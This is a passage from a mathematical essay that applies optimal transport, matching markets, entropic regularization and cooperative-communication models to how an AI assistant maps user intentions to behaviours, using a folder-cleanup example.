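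The list also leaves out that a firm cares which worker it gets, whereas archiving has no preference about whose files it is applied to. Fahli and Galichon make the same objection to treating shopping as a matching market, because only the consumers choose. The second set of totals and its prices are then the analyst's tools, not the result of behaviours bargaining for a share. Stability just means that nobody would prefer a different behaviour at the current prices. Ana and Ben satisfy this when a review costs 3, so the prices are still useful.

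The limit on behaviours matters more. If the reviewer has time for both requests, Ana gets 8, Ben gets 9 and there is nothing to allocate. In general, dropping the totals for behaviours leaves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{x,y}\pi_{xy}\Phi_{xy} \;=\; \sum_x p_x \max_y \Phi_{xy}.$$

Every row of the table is now a separate problem, and its solution is the best behaviour for that intention. All the *v<sub>y</sub>* are zero. An ordinary reward function that depends on the intention gives the same answer. It may still be very hard to find out what somebody wants, but transport doesn't help with that. Fahli and Galichon make the corresponding point about labour markets, where workers may choose the occupation they are best at if the number of jobs in each occupation can adjust freely.

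### What could fix the totals

The matching literature does not discuss what a total for behaviours would mean for an AI assistant, so any answer is an inference. The most convincing is that the behaviours use something scarce, such as human review or computing time. Suppose a company receives 100 requests and can review 30 of them. The best policy is to review the 30 that would gain most from it, and the shadow price of a review then lies between the 30th-largest gain and the 31st.

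Shapley and Shubik analyse a similar market, which they take from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Eight people each have a horse to sell, and ten each want to buy one. The horses are identical, so they all sell for the same price. Five are sold, for between $21 and $21.50 each. The floor is set by the buyer with the sixth-highest valuation and the ceiling by the seller with the sixth-lowest, although neither of them trades.

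This scarcity is real, but it limits a resource rather than a behaviour. It sets a maximum instead of an exact total, so the price falls to zero when reviewers have time to spare. If some behaviours take ten minutes of computing and others take an hour, the limit applies to the total time and not to the number of requests. Fahli and Galichon warn that whole-number totals may no longer guarantee whole assignments once other constraints are added. The best plan on paper might then be to review half of a request. If long jobs slow each other down, the surplus of a pair depends on what everybody else gets, and ordinary transport no longer applies. A company could also review requests in the order they arrive, which respects the limit but isn't a transport problem because it doesn't maximise any surplus.

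A designer might instead want variety. If a whole class asks an assistant for an essay topic, the teacher won't want thirty essays on the same one. A quota for each topic turns this into a transport problem, and a negative *v<sub>y</sub>* acts as a subsidy for topics that too few students would choose. But a topic probably loses value gradually as more students get it, which a quota describes only crudely. In the folder example, it is hard to see why anyone would want variety. A rule that held the assistant to the shares in the second log would fail at least a tenth of people and benefit nobody.

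The totals could also represent a prior, a starting guess about how often each behaviour is appropriate. This guess might come from what human assistants do. But a guess based on what people tend to want would repeat information already in the shares of intentions, and holding the system to a guess based on its own past behaviour would preserve past mistakes. A prior seems better suited to discouraging unusual behaviour than to forbidding it.

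These difficulties don't arise with the auditor's logs, because the assistant has already acted. Transport can therefore be useful for auditing an assistant even if it works poorly for deciding what the assistant should do next.

### Between fixed and free totals

Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed totals with penalties for missing them. In the version that Galichon and Henry give, the problem becomes

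$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{x,y} c_{xy}\pi_{xy} \;+\; \kappa_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_X\,\|\,p) \;+\; \kappa_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_Y\,\|\,q),$$

where π<sub>*X*</sub> and π<sub>*Y*</sub> are the totals that the coupling actually produces, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the penalties. *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026) describes the limits. If both weights go to infinity, the totals are fixed and ordinary transport returns. If only κ<sub>1</sub> does, the intentions are fixed and the behaviours are flexible, a case known as semi-relaxed transport.

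The semi-relaxed version seems right for an assistant, because a designer can't change how many people want each thing. Relaxing those totals as well would let the system improve its score by leaving difficult requests unanswered, which might be sensible if it can refer them to somebody else. *On the Convergence of Semi-Relaxed Sinkhorn with Marginal Constraint and OT Distance* (2022) distinguishes both versions from partial transport, which keeps the constraints linear but loosens them so that some mass can stay where it is.

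To see what the penalty does, suppose there are 100 requests like Ana's, 100 like Ben's, and a target of reviewing half. The company can exceed the target at a cost. All of Ana's group get a review, and the question is how many of Ben's group do. Let *r* be the share of all requests that get one. Raising *r* slightly gains 2 per extra review and costs κ<sub>2</sub> ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) in additional penalty. Setting the two equal gives

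$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/\kappa_2}}.$$

The company reviews about 110 requests when κ<sub>2</sub> = 10, close to the target of 100, but about 146 when κ<sub>2</sub> = 2 and about 196 when κ<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how much the matching structure matters.

The form of the penalty also matters. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which rescales the totals smoothly, with total variation, which adds a nearly constant penalty for each unit of deviation. In the review example, a constant penalty below 2 per extra review would lead the company to review everything, while a penalty above 2 would keep it exactly at the target. The constant penalty suits a company that can hire more reviewers at a fixed wage, while the smooth penalty suits one whose reviewers become harder to find as it needs more of them.

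The prices remain meaningful in either case. *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* cites a result that, for a family of penalties including Kullback–Leibler, an optimal unbalanced plan is also an optimal ordinary plan for the totals it produces.

### Two meanings of many-to-many

When the company reviews 146 requests, 46 people in Ben's group get a review and 54 don't. The group is matched with two behaviours, but each person gets only one, like the people who wanted disk space in the folder example. Optimal transport can handle this kind of many-to-many matching.

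The phrase has another meaning in economics, where it usually describes an agent who has several partners at once. A consultant may work for several firms, while each firm hires several consultants. Fahli and Galichon explain that ordinary transport still works if a firm's surplus is the sum of what each worker contributes, but fails if the contributions depend on one another. Becker's account of polygamy gives an example. He supposes that a single person produces 5 units, a couple 13, a man with two women 20, and a man with three women 26. Three couples then produce 39 units, while one household of four and two single men produce 36. A table with one number for each pair cannot express these figures, because what the third woman adds depends on who is already there.

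Diminishing returns of this kind are fairly harmless, but complementary partners can leave a market with no workable prices. Suppose a company has two reviewers. One project is worth 3 if both of them check it and nothing otherwise, and another is worth 2 if either of them does. The first project should get both reviewers. But each reviewer must then cost at least 2, or it would be profitable to hire one for the second project. Together they would cost at least 4, which is more than the first project is worth.

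Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, proved that a stable equilibrium exists if every firm regards workers as gross substitutes, meaning that a firm that wants a worker still wants them when other workers' wages rise and theirs stays the same. The first project violates this condition because a higher price for one reviewer makes the other useless to it. Echenique and Oviedo (2006), in *A theory of stability in many-to-many matching markets*, use a version without wages, in which a firm that would hire someone from a pool of candidates would also hire them from any smaller pool that includes them.

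Stability is harder to define when both sides can have several partners. Echenique and Oviedo describe a market with three firms and three workers in which everyone has two partners and the matching is in the core. One firm would like to fire one of its workers, and in practice it could. But the definition of the core requires a group that breaks away to deal only with its own members, and the firm cannot form such a group without the worker it wants to fire, who would object. The core can also be empty. Echenique and Oviedo therefore prefer definitions under which participants can end a partnership on their own or keep their existing ties to outsiders. They show that a stable matching exists if one side's preferences satisfy the substitutes condition and the other side's satisfy a stronger form of it.

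Other definitions suit other markets. *Pseudo-Substitutability* (2026) considers only deviations by pairs, because hospitals often negotiate with one doctor at a time. *The Stable Marriage Problem* (2021) reports Marilda Sotomayor's example of a matching that no pair can improve on, and no group can either if its members cut all their outside ties. But a group can improve on it if its members keep some of those ties. Hatfield and Milgrom's 2005 model matches people through contracts that also specify terms such as a salary. Echenique and Oviedo believe that their own main results extend to this model.

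For AI assistants, defining a behaviour as a complete course of action avoids part of this problem. "Back up the files, then delete them" is then one behaviour, and its surplus can reflect how the two steps depend on each other. This makes the list of behaviours much longer, since twenty optional steps can form about a million combinations. The definition doesn't help when one behaviour serves several people, as with the team that shares a folder. The surplus then depends on the whole group, and a table of pairs leaves out disagreements between members.

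### When nothing can change hands

Stability guarantees efficiency only when participants can pay each other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied matching without payments in 1962. In their procedure, members of one side make offers in order of preference, and each member of the other side keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest. The procedure always ends in a stable matching, but it may not be the matching with the highest total value.

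In Becker's example, if every couple must split its output equally, the second man and the first woman get 4.5 each together, compared with 3.5 and 4 in the best assignment. They leave their partners, who then get 2 each, and the total falls from 15 to 13. If payments were allowed, the first man could offer the first woman 5 to stay. Fahli and Galichon report that stability can force extreme inequality when partners' preferences are aligned in this way, and they warn against treating every stable matching as the solution of a transport problem with fixed surpluses. Some special cases still have a transport structure, such as some models with random variation in tastes.

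A person can pay the company that runs an assistant, but has nothing obvious to give the assistant itself. They can spend time clarifying a request or waiting in a queue, but no one else receives that time. People who share a limited resource could compensate each other, perhaps with credits for reviews, but this would be a market among users in which the assistant doesn't trade.

A company can avoid payments by using the prices only to calculate how much one more review would be worth, but it must then compare surpluses across people. Shapley and Shubik defend measuring surpluses in money mainly for open marketplaces, where many people buy and sell. Willingness to pay would also favour rich users over those who need help most. Satisfaction scores avoid this, but they are easy to inflate. Ben, for whom a review is worth 2, could get it ahead of Ana by claiming that it would add 5 to his result.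 If reviews had a price, he would have to pay at least 4 for it, but without payments the lie costs him nothing.

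## Entropy and soft assignments

Optimal plans tend to use few of the possible pairs of intention and behaviour. In the folder example, everybody with intention T gets deletion. Fahli and Galichon report that some optimal plan always uses at most one pair fewer than the total number of intentions and behaviours, so three of each require at most five of the nine pairs. A small change in the scores can also change the best plan completely. Suppose half of an assistant's users want temporary files deleted and half want their files sorted, and the assistant performs each behaviour half the time. If the right behaviour scores slightly higher than the wrong one, the best plan gives everybody the right one, but if an error in the scores even slightly reverses that order, everybody gets the wrong one.

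Entropy regularization softens such plans by adding a reward for spreading mass over more pairs. It is mostly a mistake to treat the resulting spread as a measure of how ambiguous or open-ended a request is.

### The exponential solution

The entropy of a coupling is *H*(π) = −Σ π<sub>*xy*</sub> log π<sub>*xy*</sub>. It is zero if all the mass lies on one pair, and it grows as the mass spreads out. The entropic transport problem keeps both sets of totals exactly as they were and changes only the objective:

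$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{x,y}\pi_{xy}\Phi_{xy} + \varepsilon H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi_{xy}=p_x,\qquad \sum_x \pi_{xy}=q_y.$$

The weight ε > 0 is the temperature and is unrelated to the tolerance ε in approximate alignment. Conventions differ between papers. *Sparsistency for Inverse Optimal Transport* (Andrade, Peyré and Poon, 2024) puts ε/2 in front of the entropy term, so a temperature of 1 there is 0.5 here. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses λ = 1/ε.

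To solve the problem, bring back the prices *u<sub>x</sub>* and *v<sub>y</sub>* for the two sets of totals, and set the derivative with respect to π<sub>*xy*</sub> to zero. This gives Φ<sub>*xy*</sub> − *u<sub>x</sub>* − *v<sub>y</sub>* − ε(log π<sub>*xy*</sub> + 1) = 0. After absorbing the constant into one of the prices,

$$\pi_{xy} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Phi_{xy}-u_x-v_y}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

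In ordinary transport, a pair whose surplus is less than the sum of its two prices gets no mass. With the entropy term, it gets a positive share that shrinks exponentially as the shortfall grows. The solution is also unique and changes smoothly with the surpluses and totals.

### Sinkhorn scaling

The remaining unknowns are the dual variables *u<sub>x</sub>* and *v<sub>y</sub>*. With the kernel *K<sub>xy</sub>* = exp(Φ<sub>*xy*</sub>/ε), the solution is *a<sub>x</sub>K<sub>xy</sub>b<sub>y</sub>*, where *a<sub>x</sub>* = exp(−*u<sub>x</sub>*/ε) multiplies a whole row and *b<sub>y</sub>* = exp(−*v<sub>y</sub>*/ε) multiplies a whole column. Sinkhorn scaling finds these multipliers by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns to their required totals. Correcting the rows disturbs the column totals, and correcting the columns disturbs the row totals, but the errors shrink as the steps repeat.

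Suppose the right behaviour has surplus 1, the wrong one has 0, and ε = 1. Half of the users want deletion and half want sorting, but the assistant deletes in 70% of cases. The kernel equals *e* ≈ 2.72 for right pairs and 1 for wrong ones.

| Step | Want deletion, get deletion | Want deletion, get sorting | Want sorting, get deletion | Want sorting, get sorting | Totals still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
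| Rows | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 | columns 0.50, 0.50 |
| Columns | 0.512 | 0.081 | 0.188 | 0.219 | rows 0.59, 0.41 |
| Rows | 0.432 | 0.068 | 0.231 | 0.269 | columns 0.66, 0.34 |
| Columns | 0.456 | 0.061 | 0.244 | 0.239 | rows 0.52, 0.48 |
| Rows | 0.441 | 0.059 | 0.252 | 0.248 | columns 0.69, 0.31 |
| Limit | 0.443 | 0.057 | 0.257 | 0.243 | none |

Each full round cuts the error by a factor of five or six. In terms of prices, the column steps make deletion cheaper and sorting more expensive until people choose deletion 70% of the time. Fahli and Galichon call the method one of the most frequently reinvented algorithms in science and list about ten other names for it.

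### What the temperature does

If the assistant deletes and sorts equally often, the kernel needs only one rescaling. Each right pair gets *e*<sup>1/ε</sup> times as much mass as each wrong pair, so the total mass on wrong pairs is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>1/ε</sup>). This is about 0.12 at ε = 0.5, 0.27 at ε = 1 and 0.38 at ε = 2.

As ε falls towards zero, the plan approaches an optimal plan of the ordinary problem. If several plans are optimal, it approaches the one with the highest entropy, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains. As ε grows, the surpluses matter less and the plan approaches *p<sub>x</sub>q<sub>y</sub>*, in which intention and behaviour are independent, as in the earlier case of an assistant that ignores what people want.

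Now drop the totals for behaviours, which an assistant usually has no reason to respect. The prices *v<sub>y</sub>* disappear, and *u<sub>x</sub>* only has to make each row add up. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each behaviour for a given intention:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\Phi_{xy}/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\Phi_{xy'}/\varepsilon)}.$$

Machine learning researchers call this rule the softmax, and economists call it the logit. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, derives it for attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each part of a text. In the folder example at ε = 1, somebody with T gets deletion with probability 0.58, and somebody with D gets something acceptable with probability 0.84. The person with D gets deletion and archiving equally often at every temperature, because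 both have the same surplus. At a very high temperature, the softmax gives every behaviour the same probability.

As in the problem without entropy, each row is now separate, so the softmax needs no Sinkhorn steps.

### Speed and smoothness

Researchers add entropy for at least four reasons, and ε means something different in each case. The most common is computation. Sinkhorn scaling consists of multiplications and divisions that graphics processors handle well, and a smooth solution lets a training procedure compute gradients. Entropy also helps when researchers know the two distributions only from samples. Paty and Cuturi (2020) report in *Regularized Optimal Transport is Ground Cost Adversarial* that the error of ordinary transport shrinks like *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> with *n* samples in *d* dimensions, compared with *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> for a regularized version. In ten dimensions, halving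 the error would take about a thousand times as much data with ordinary transport and four times as much with the regularized version.

If this is the reason, ε should be as small as the computation allows. Fahli and Galichon note that there is no default value, because only the ratio Φ/ε matters, and that small values cause numerical trouble. With a surplus of 1 and ε = 0.001, for example, the kernel contains *e*<sup>1000</sup>, which is too large for a standard floating-point number. The temperature in attention was also chosen for a practical reason, unrelated to what anybody wants. The original Transformer uses the square root of the number of dimensions, which Litman justifies as a way to keep the scores on a stable scale.

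### Tastes that nobody recorded

In 2006 the economists Eugene Choo and Aloysius Siow used the same mathematics to describe marriages. People who look alike in the data marry different kinds of partner, perhaps because they have tastes that the data leave out. Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026), in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*, write the surplus of a couple as Φ<sub>*xy*</sub> plus one random term for the man's taste for women of type *y* and another for the woman's taste for men of type *x*. If all these terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard type I extreme value distribution, the number of marriages is

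$$\mu_{xy} = \sqrt{\mu_{x0}\,\mu_{0y}}\;\exp(\Phi_{xy}/2),$$

where μ<sub>*x*0</sub> and μ<sub>0*y*</sub> count the single men and women of each type. The 2 appears because both partners have tastes. An assistant's behaviours have none, so only the user's terms would remain and the temperature would be the scale of those tastes.

In this account, no individual match is random. At ε = 1 in the balanced example, 27% of people get the "wrong" behaviour because they prefer it, unlike most people with the same recorded intention. An assistant that picked at random with probabilities of 73% and 27% would reproduce the population shares, but it would give only 61% of people what they prefer. A temperature that measures unrecorded tastes is therefore a reason to learn more about each user rather than to randomise.

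Such a temperature is a property of people, but it is hard to measure. According to Chiappori and colleagues, data on who matches with whom in one market determine the surpluses only if the researcher assumes a distribution for the tastes. For example, a three-to-one split between two behaviours fits a surplus gap of 1 with ε = 0.91, or a gap of 0.1 with ε = 0.091. Separating the surplus gap from ε requires restrictions on the surpluses or data from several markets.

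The extreme value distribution is also a strong assumption. It makes a person's tastes for different behaviours independent, although somebody who likes one way of archiving will probably like another. Galichon and Salanié showed that other distributions lead to the same kind of problem with a different entropy term. But as long as tastes can take any value, every pair still gets some mass. This is reasonable for marriage, but in the folder example it would mean that some people who want their temporary files deleted are happiest if the assistant sorts the folder and deletes nothing. It seems more natural to conclude that somebody recorded their intention wrongly.

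### A price on information

An assistant may also fail to match behaviours to intentions because finding out what people want takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) studies a decision maker who can learn anything about the situation before acting, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of information. The paper measures information by the average reduction in entropy. For an assistant, the penalty is λ times the mutual information between intention and behaviour, which is zero if the assistant treats everybody alike. Mutual information is also central to rate-distortion theory, the study of lossy compression. With both totals fixed, it equals a constant minus *H*(π), so penalising information and rewarding entropy lead to the same plan.

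Without fixed behaviour totals, the two differ. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, divides the decision maker's problem into two steps. The inner step is entropic transport for given behaviour totals *q*, and the outer step chooses the best *q*. The result is a softmax with weights:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{q_y\exp(\Phi_{xy}/\lambda)}{\sum_{y'}q_{y'}\exp(\Phi_{xy'}/\lambda)}.$$

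At the best *q*, every behaviour in use has the same dual potential, which can be set to zero. If the potentials differed, shifting mass from one behaviour to another would improve the objective. The behaviour totals therefore come from the assistant's own decision about which behaviours to keep using, which is a more natural origin than a quota.

In the folder example, accepted pairs have surplus 1 and information is measured in natural logarithms. If λ is above about 1.18, the best policy is to delete the temporary files without looking further, which satisfies 70% of people. At λ = 0.5, the assistant gathers imperfect information before acting. It then sorts in 24% of cases, deletes in 76% and satisfies 88% of people. It never archives at any positive λ, because deletion satisfies everybody who would accept archiving. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) uses the term "consideration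 set" for the behaviours that remain. The plain softmax at the same temperature satisfies only 83% of people, partly because it still archives for people who wanted something else.

The two rules also treat duplicates differently. If a designer adds a second archiving method that everyone values exactly like the first, the chance that somebody with T gets deletion falls from 58% to 48% under the softmax at ε = 1. Matějka and McKay prove that when a decision maker is penalised for acquiring information, adding a duplicate doesn't change the chances of the other options.

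If ε is a price of information, one could try to measure it by the time or computation an assistant spends to learn something about the user. It should also vary with the situation, and *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) allows for this. The paper gives the example of clearly organised information, which makes it easy to learn which option is better. A folder with sensible file names would then have a lower ε than a chaotic one, even if both users wanted the same thing.

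### Protection against a wrong cost

Paty and Cuturi give a reason that is closer to the concerns of AI safety, where the costs come from data and may be wrong. They show that entropic transport gives the same value as ordinary transport against an opponent who changes the costs to make the problem as expensive as possible. In terms of costs,

$$\min_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{x,y} c_{xy}\pi_{xy} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p\otimes q)\Bigr] = \max_{c'}\Bigl[T_{c'} - \varepsilon\sum_{x,y}p_xq_y\bigl(e^{(c'_{xy}-c_{xy})/\varepsilon}-1\bigr)\Bigr],$$

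where *T*<sub>*c*′</sub> is the lowest possible transport cost when the costs are *c*′, and *p* ⊗ *q* is the independent coupling. The last term penalises the opponent for raising costs. If ε is small, even a slight increase is expensive and the opponent stays close to the original costs. If ε is large, the opponent has more freedom. A designer would therefore choose ε according to how wrong the costs might be.

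In the worst case, however, right and wrong behaviours can cost the same, which makes every assignment equally good. This happens in the balanced example, where the right behaviour costs 0 and the wrong one costs 1, because the opponent at ε = 1 changes both costs to 0.38. Paty and Cuturi prove that, whatever the original costs, entropic regularization has some worst-case cost that makes every assignment equally good, and they acknowledge that such a cost is a poor measure of how different two things are. Spreading mass may still be a reasonable precaution when all the costs are doubtful, but it makes little sense when some of them are certain. Paty and Cuturi also analyse penalties other than entropy, including some with a separate weight for each pair, which could protect against errors in the doubtful costs without treating every cost as equally unreliable.

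### Entropy and ambiguity

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the latent ambiguity of an input as the entropy of its possible interpretations. For "Clean up this folder", the shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three interpretations. For "Delete the temporary files in this folder" it would be near zero. The entropy of a coupling contains this quantity as a separate part:

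$$H(\pi) = H(p) + \sum_x p_x\, H\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the entropy of the intentions, which the temperature ε cannot change because their totals are fixed. Raising ε can only make behaviour more varied for people who want the same thing. That variation might represent indifference, unrecorded tastes or mistakes, but not doubt about what the instruction means.

Entropy also fails to capture ambiguity, which concerns which pairs are acceptable, because it spreads mass over all pairs with a finite cost, acceptable or not. Under the softmax at ε = 1, a person who has unambiguously asked for deletion still gets something else 42% of the time. The failure rate also depends on how finely the designer divides up the unacceptable behaviours. With three behaviours, one of them acceptable, ε = 0.19 keeps failures to 1%. With a million behaviours and still only one acceptable,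 the same ε produces failures more than 99.9% of the time, even though the person and the request are the same.

One remedy is to measure entropy relative to a reference distribution that gives little weight to silly behaviours, as Litman does in a variant of attention and as developers do when they train a language model on rewards while keeping it close to a reference model. Another is to replace entropy with a different penalty. Litman shows that using half the sum of squared probabilities gives a rule called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any negative result to zero. With surpluses of 0 and 1, sparsemax divides the probability equally among the acceptable behaviours and gives the rest zero, however many unacceptable behaviours there are, but the quality of its output still depends on the quality of the scores.

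The mismatch also matters when judging a system from outside. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for inputs where latent ambiguity is high but the model's outputs have low entropy. This criterion would flag a model that always sorts the folder. But if only people with T and D typed the instruction, in equal numbers, always deleting the temporary files would satisfy all of them and still count as a collapse with a low enough ambiguity threshold. Varied outputs don't guarantee success either, since they can all be things nobody asked for.

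### Forbidden pairs

The most direct way to keep mass off an unacceptable pair is to give it infinite cost. Its entry in the kernel is then zero, and it stays zero because Sinkhorn scaling only multiplies entries. But a solution exists only if some coupling has the required totals and uses only allowed pairs, which the test on groups of intentions checks. Wang and colleagues therefore state that the scaling converges "if the limit exists".

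In the folder example, only one coupling for the first log avoids every unacceptable pair, so the temperature has no effect. The second log fails the test, so the procedure never converges. After row steps it approaches a table that serves everybody but deletes in 40% of cases instead of 30%, and after column steps it approaches one with the right behaviour totals but only 30% of people wanting deletion.

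A large finite cost only hides this problem. Sinkhorn scaling then returns a table for the second log too, and a user will miss the failure unless they inspect the entries for unacceptable pairs. If the behaviour totals are free, infinite costs are harmless as long as every intention has at least one acceptable behaviour. The softmax then applies within each row's acceptable set. It divides people with D equally between deletion and archiving if the two are equally good, and favours archiving if that is better, to an extent that depends on ε. This is a sensible use of entropy because it only affects the choice among acceptable behaviours.

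### One temperature for every request

People rarely know the acceptable set exactly, so a designer might use learned scores with a single temperature ε for every request. Suppose a system scores two responses to "Delete the temporary files" at 0.9 and 0.8, where the second also deletes some logs that the user needs. It gives the same two scores to a rhymed and an unrhymed birthday poem. At ε = 0.1, the lower-scoring response has a 27% chance in both cases, which is fine for the poem but alarming for the files. At ε = 0.02, the chance falls to 0.7% in both cases, which makes the files safer but also means that almost every poem rhymes.

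Better scores would help, since losing the logs should carry a penalty far larger than 0.1, but tastes in poetry would still vary more than tastes in file deletion, and some requests would still be harder to understand than others. If the temperature represents variation in taste or difficulty of understanding, it has to vary with the request. The mathematics allows this. *Can looser ties sustain marriage?* (2026) models marriage and divorce with a separate scale of unobserved taste for each type of man and woman, so its objective contains a separate entropy for each type, weighted by that type's scale. For an assistant with free behaviour totals, this means a softmax with its own ε for each intention.

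Someone then has to decide how open each request is, which is the information the temperature was supposed to provide. A single number per request also cannot distinguish a request with many good answers from one that different people mean differently. Someone who wants a birthday poem may be happy with any of a thousand poems, so a high temperature among the good ones does no harm. "Clean up this folder" looks open too, but most people who type it accept only one behaviour, and which one varies from person to person. An assistant that knows only the instruction satisfies 70% of these users by always deleting the temporary files. If it instead raises the temperature until it chooses evenly among its three behaviours, it satisfies only 43%.

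## Communication as the transport of beliefs

People choose their words, so an instruction can carry more information than its literal meaning. Somebody who typed "Clean up this folder" could have typed "Delete the temporary files", which is weak evidence that they wanted something else. Wang and colleagues based a theory of communication on such inferences and showed that it amounts to entropic transport. Their model is the closest existing one to a transport formulation of value learning, although it matches messages to meanings rather than intentions to behaviours.

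### A teacher, a learner and one table

A teacher has a hypothesis in mind and selects data to convey it, and a learner infers the hypothesis from the data. The data could be examples in a classroom, gestures or sentences. Both start from a common ground, which consists of a prior over hypotheses, a prior over data and a consistency matrix *M*. The entry *M<sub>dh</sub>* is zero if the data *d* rule out the hypothesis *h*, and increases with how well they fit.

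The teacher's cost for a pair is

$$C^T_{dh} = -\log P_L(h\mid d) + S_T(d),$$

where *P<sub>L</sub>*(*h* | *d*) is the probability that the learner infers *h* from *d*, and *S<sub>T</sub>*(*d*) is the teacher's expense in producing *d*, such as the effort of typing a long sentence. The logarithm term is zero if the learner is certain to infer the right hypothesis, and it grows without limit as that becomes less likely. The learner's cost is the mirror image,

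$$C^L_{dh} = -\log P_T(d\mid h) + S_L(h),$$

where *P<sub>T</sub>*(*d* | *h*) is the probability that the teacher would choose *d* to convey *h*, and *S<sub>L</sub>*(*h*) depends on how plausible the learner found *h* beforehand.

Each agent solves an entropic transport problem with these costs. The two priors set the row and column totals, and the temperature is 1/λ, so a large λ makes the choices nearly deterministic. Wang and colleagues call the solutions Sinkhorn plans. To fill in the costs, each agent must guess how the other behaves, and the simplest guess is that the other uses *M* as given. A literal learner divides each row of *M*, which corresponds to one piece of data, by the row's total. The teacher then raises the entries of the resulting table to the power λ and applies Sinkhorn scaling.

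Scaling multiplies whole rows and columns, so it leaves cross-product ratios such as *M*<sub>11</sub>*M*<sub>22</sub>/(*M*<sub>12</sub>*M*<sub>21</sub>) unchanged. For a given λ, these ratios and the two priors determine the plan. The teacher's expense *S<sub>T</sub>*(*d*) does not affect the plan, because it multiplies every entry in a row by the same factor and scaling corrects the row totals. For the same reason, the teacher and the learner arrive at the same plan, whether the teacher expects a literal learner or one who has already thought about the teacher's choices.

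### How many rounds of reasoning

Suppose equal numbers of people want T, S and D, and that they use three instructions equally often. A 1 means that the instruction fits the intention:

| Instruction | T | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up this folder" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Remove what I don't need" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Delete the temporary files" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, "Clean up this folder" could mean any of the three intentions. But people who intend T or D can give more specific instructions, so this vague one should come mainly from people who intend S. Each round of scaling strengthens this inference. The last column gives the average probability that the learner infers the right hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues call the cooperative index.

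| Reasoning | "Clean up" means T | "Clean up" means S | "Clean up" means D | "Remove" means T | "Remove" means D | Cooperative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One round | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Several earlier theories differ mainly in where they stop. Pedagogical reasoning, a model of how people teach by example, continues until the table no longer changes. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 to explain how people read between the lines, usually stops after one or two rounds. It starts from a literal listener *L*<sub>0</sub>. A pragmatic speaker then chooses an utterance *u* for a meaning *m* with probability

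$$S_1(u\mid m) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L_0(m\mid u) - C(u)]\bigr),$$

where *C*(*u*) is the cost of the utterance and α plays the role of λ. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. With α = 1 and no utterance costs, the result is the middle row of the table.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a model of value alignment in which a robot has to work out a person's goal from their actions. Wang and colleagues also include this model, and classify it as one round of scaling, after which the robot picks the single best action instead of choosing at random. This is a simplification, because Fisac and colleagues define the person's choices and the robot's interpretation as a fixed point, where each already takes the other into account. The person in their model also wants the task done, and informs the robot only as far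 as that helps.

### From a belief to an action

If the data are instructions and the hypotheses are intentions, the theory describes how an assistant should interpret a request, but not what it should then do. The matrix *M* records which instructions fit which intentions, and the acceptance relation records which behaviours satisfy those intentions. Wang and colleagues do not discuss how to combine the two. An assistant could, for example, choose the behaviour *y* with the highest expected surplus Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x* | *d*)Φ<sub>*xy*</sub>, where *P*(*x* | *d*) is the probability it assigns to the intention *x* after the instruction *d*.

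The intention then influences the behaviour only through the words:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_d P_T(d\mid x)\,P(y\mid d).$$

This restricts which couplings of intentions and behaviours an assistant can produce. If everyone types the same instruction, all rows of the table are identical, as in the earlier case of an assistant that ignores intentions. A designer who solves the transport problem between intentions and behaviours without this restriction may get a plan that no assistant could carry out.

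Good communication and good behaviour are also different aims. After one round of reasoning, "Remove what I don't need" still leaves the assistant unsure whether the person has T or D. This uncertainty lowers the cooperative index but is harmless, because deletion is acceptable under both. Confusing S with T is a real failure, but the index counts both mistakes the same way.

### Small differences in common ground

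No two people understand words in exactly the same way, and surely neither do a person and a language model. Wang and colleagues prove that the plan changes continuously with *M* and with both priors, as long as a plan exists, so two agents whose assumptions are close enough will have similar plans. When all entries of *M* are positive, the plan is also differentiable, so an agent that discovers a small error in its assumptions can estimate the corrected plan without recomputing it from scratch. In simulations, this estimate worked very well for errors in *M* but only modestly for errors in the priors.

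Continuity alone guarantees little about a difference of any particular size. In an example from the paper's supplement, the teacher's matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 6\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

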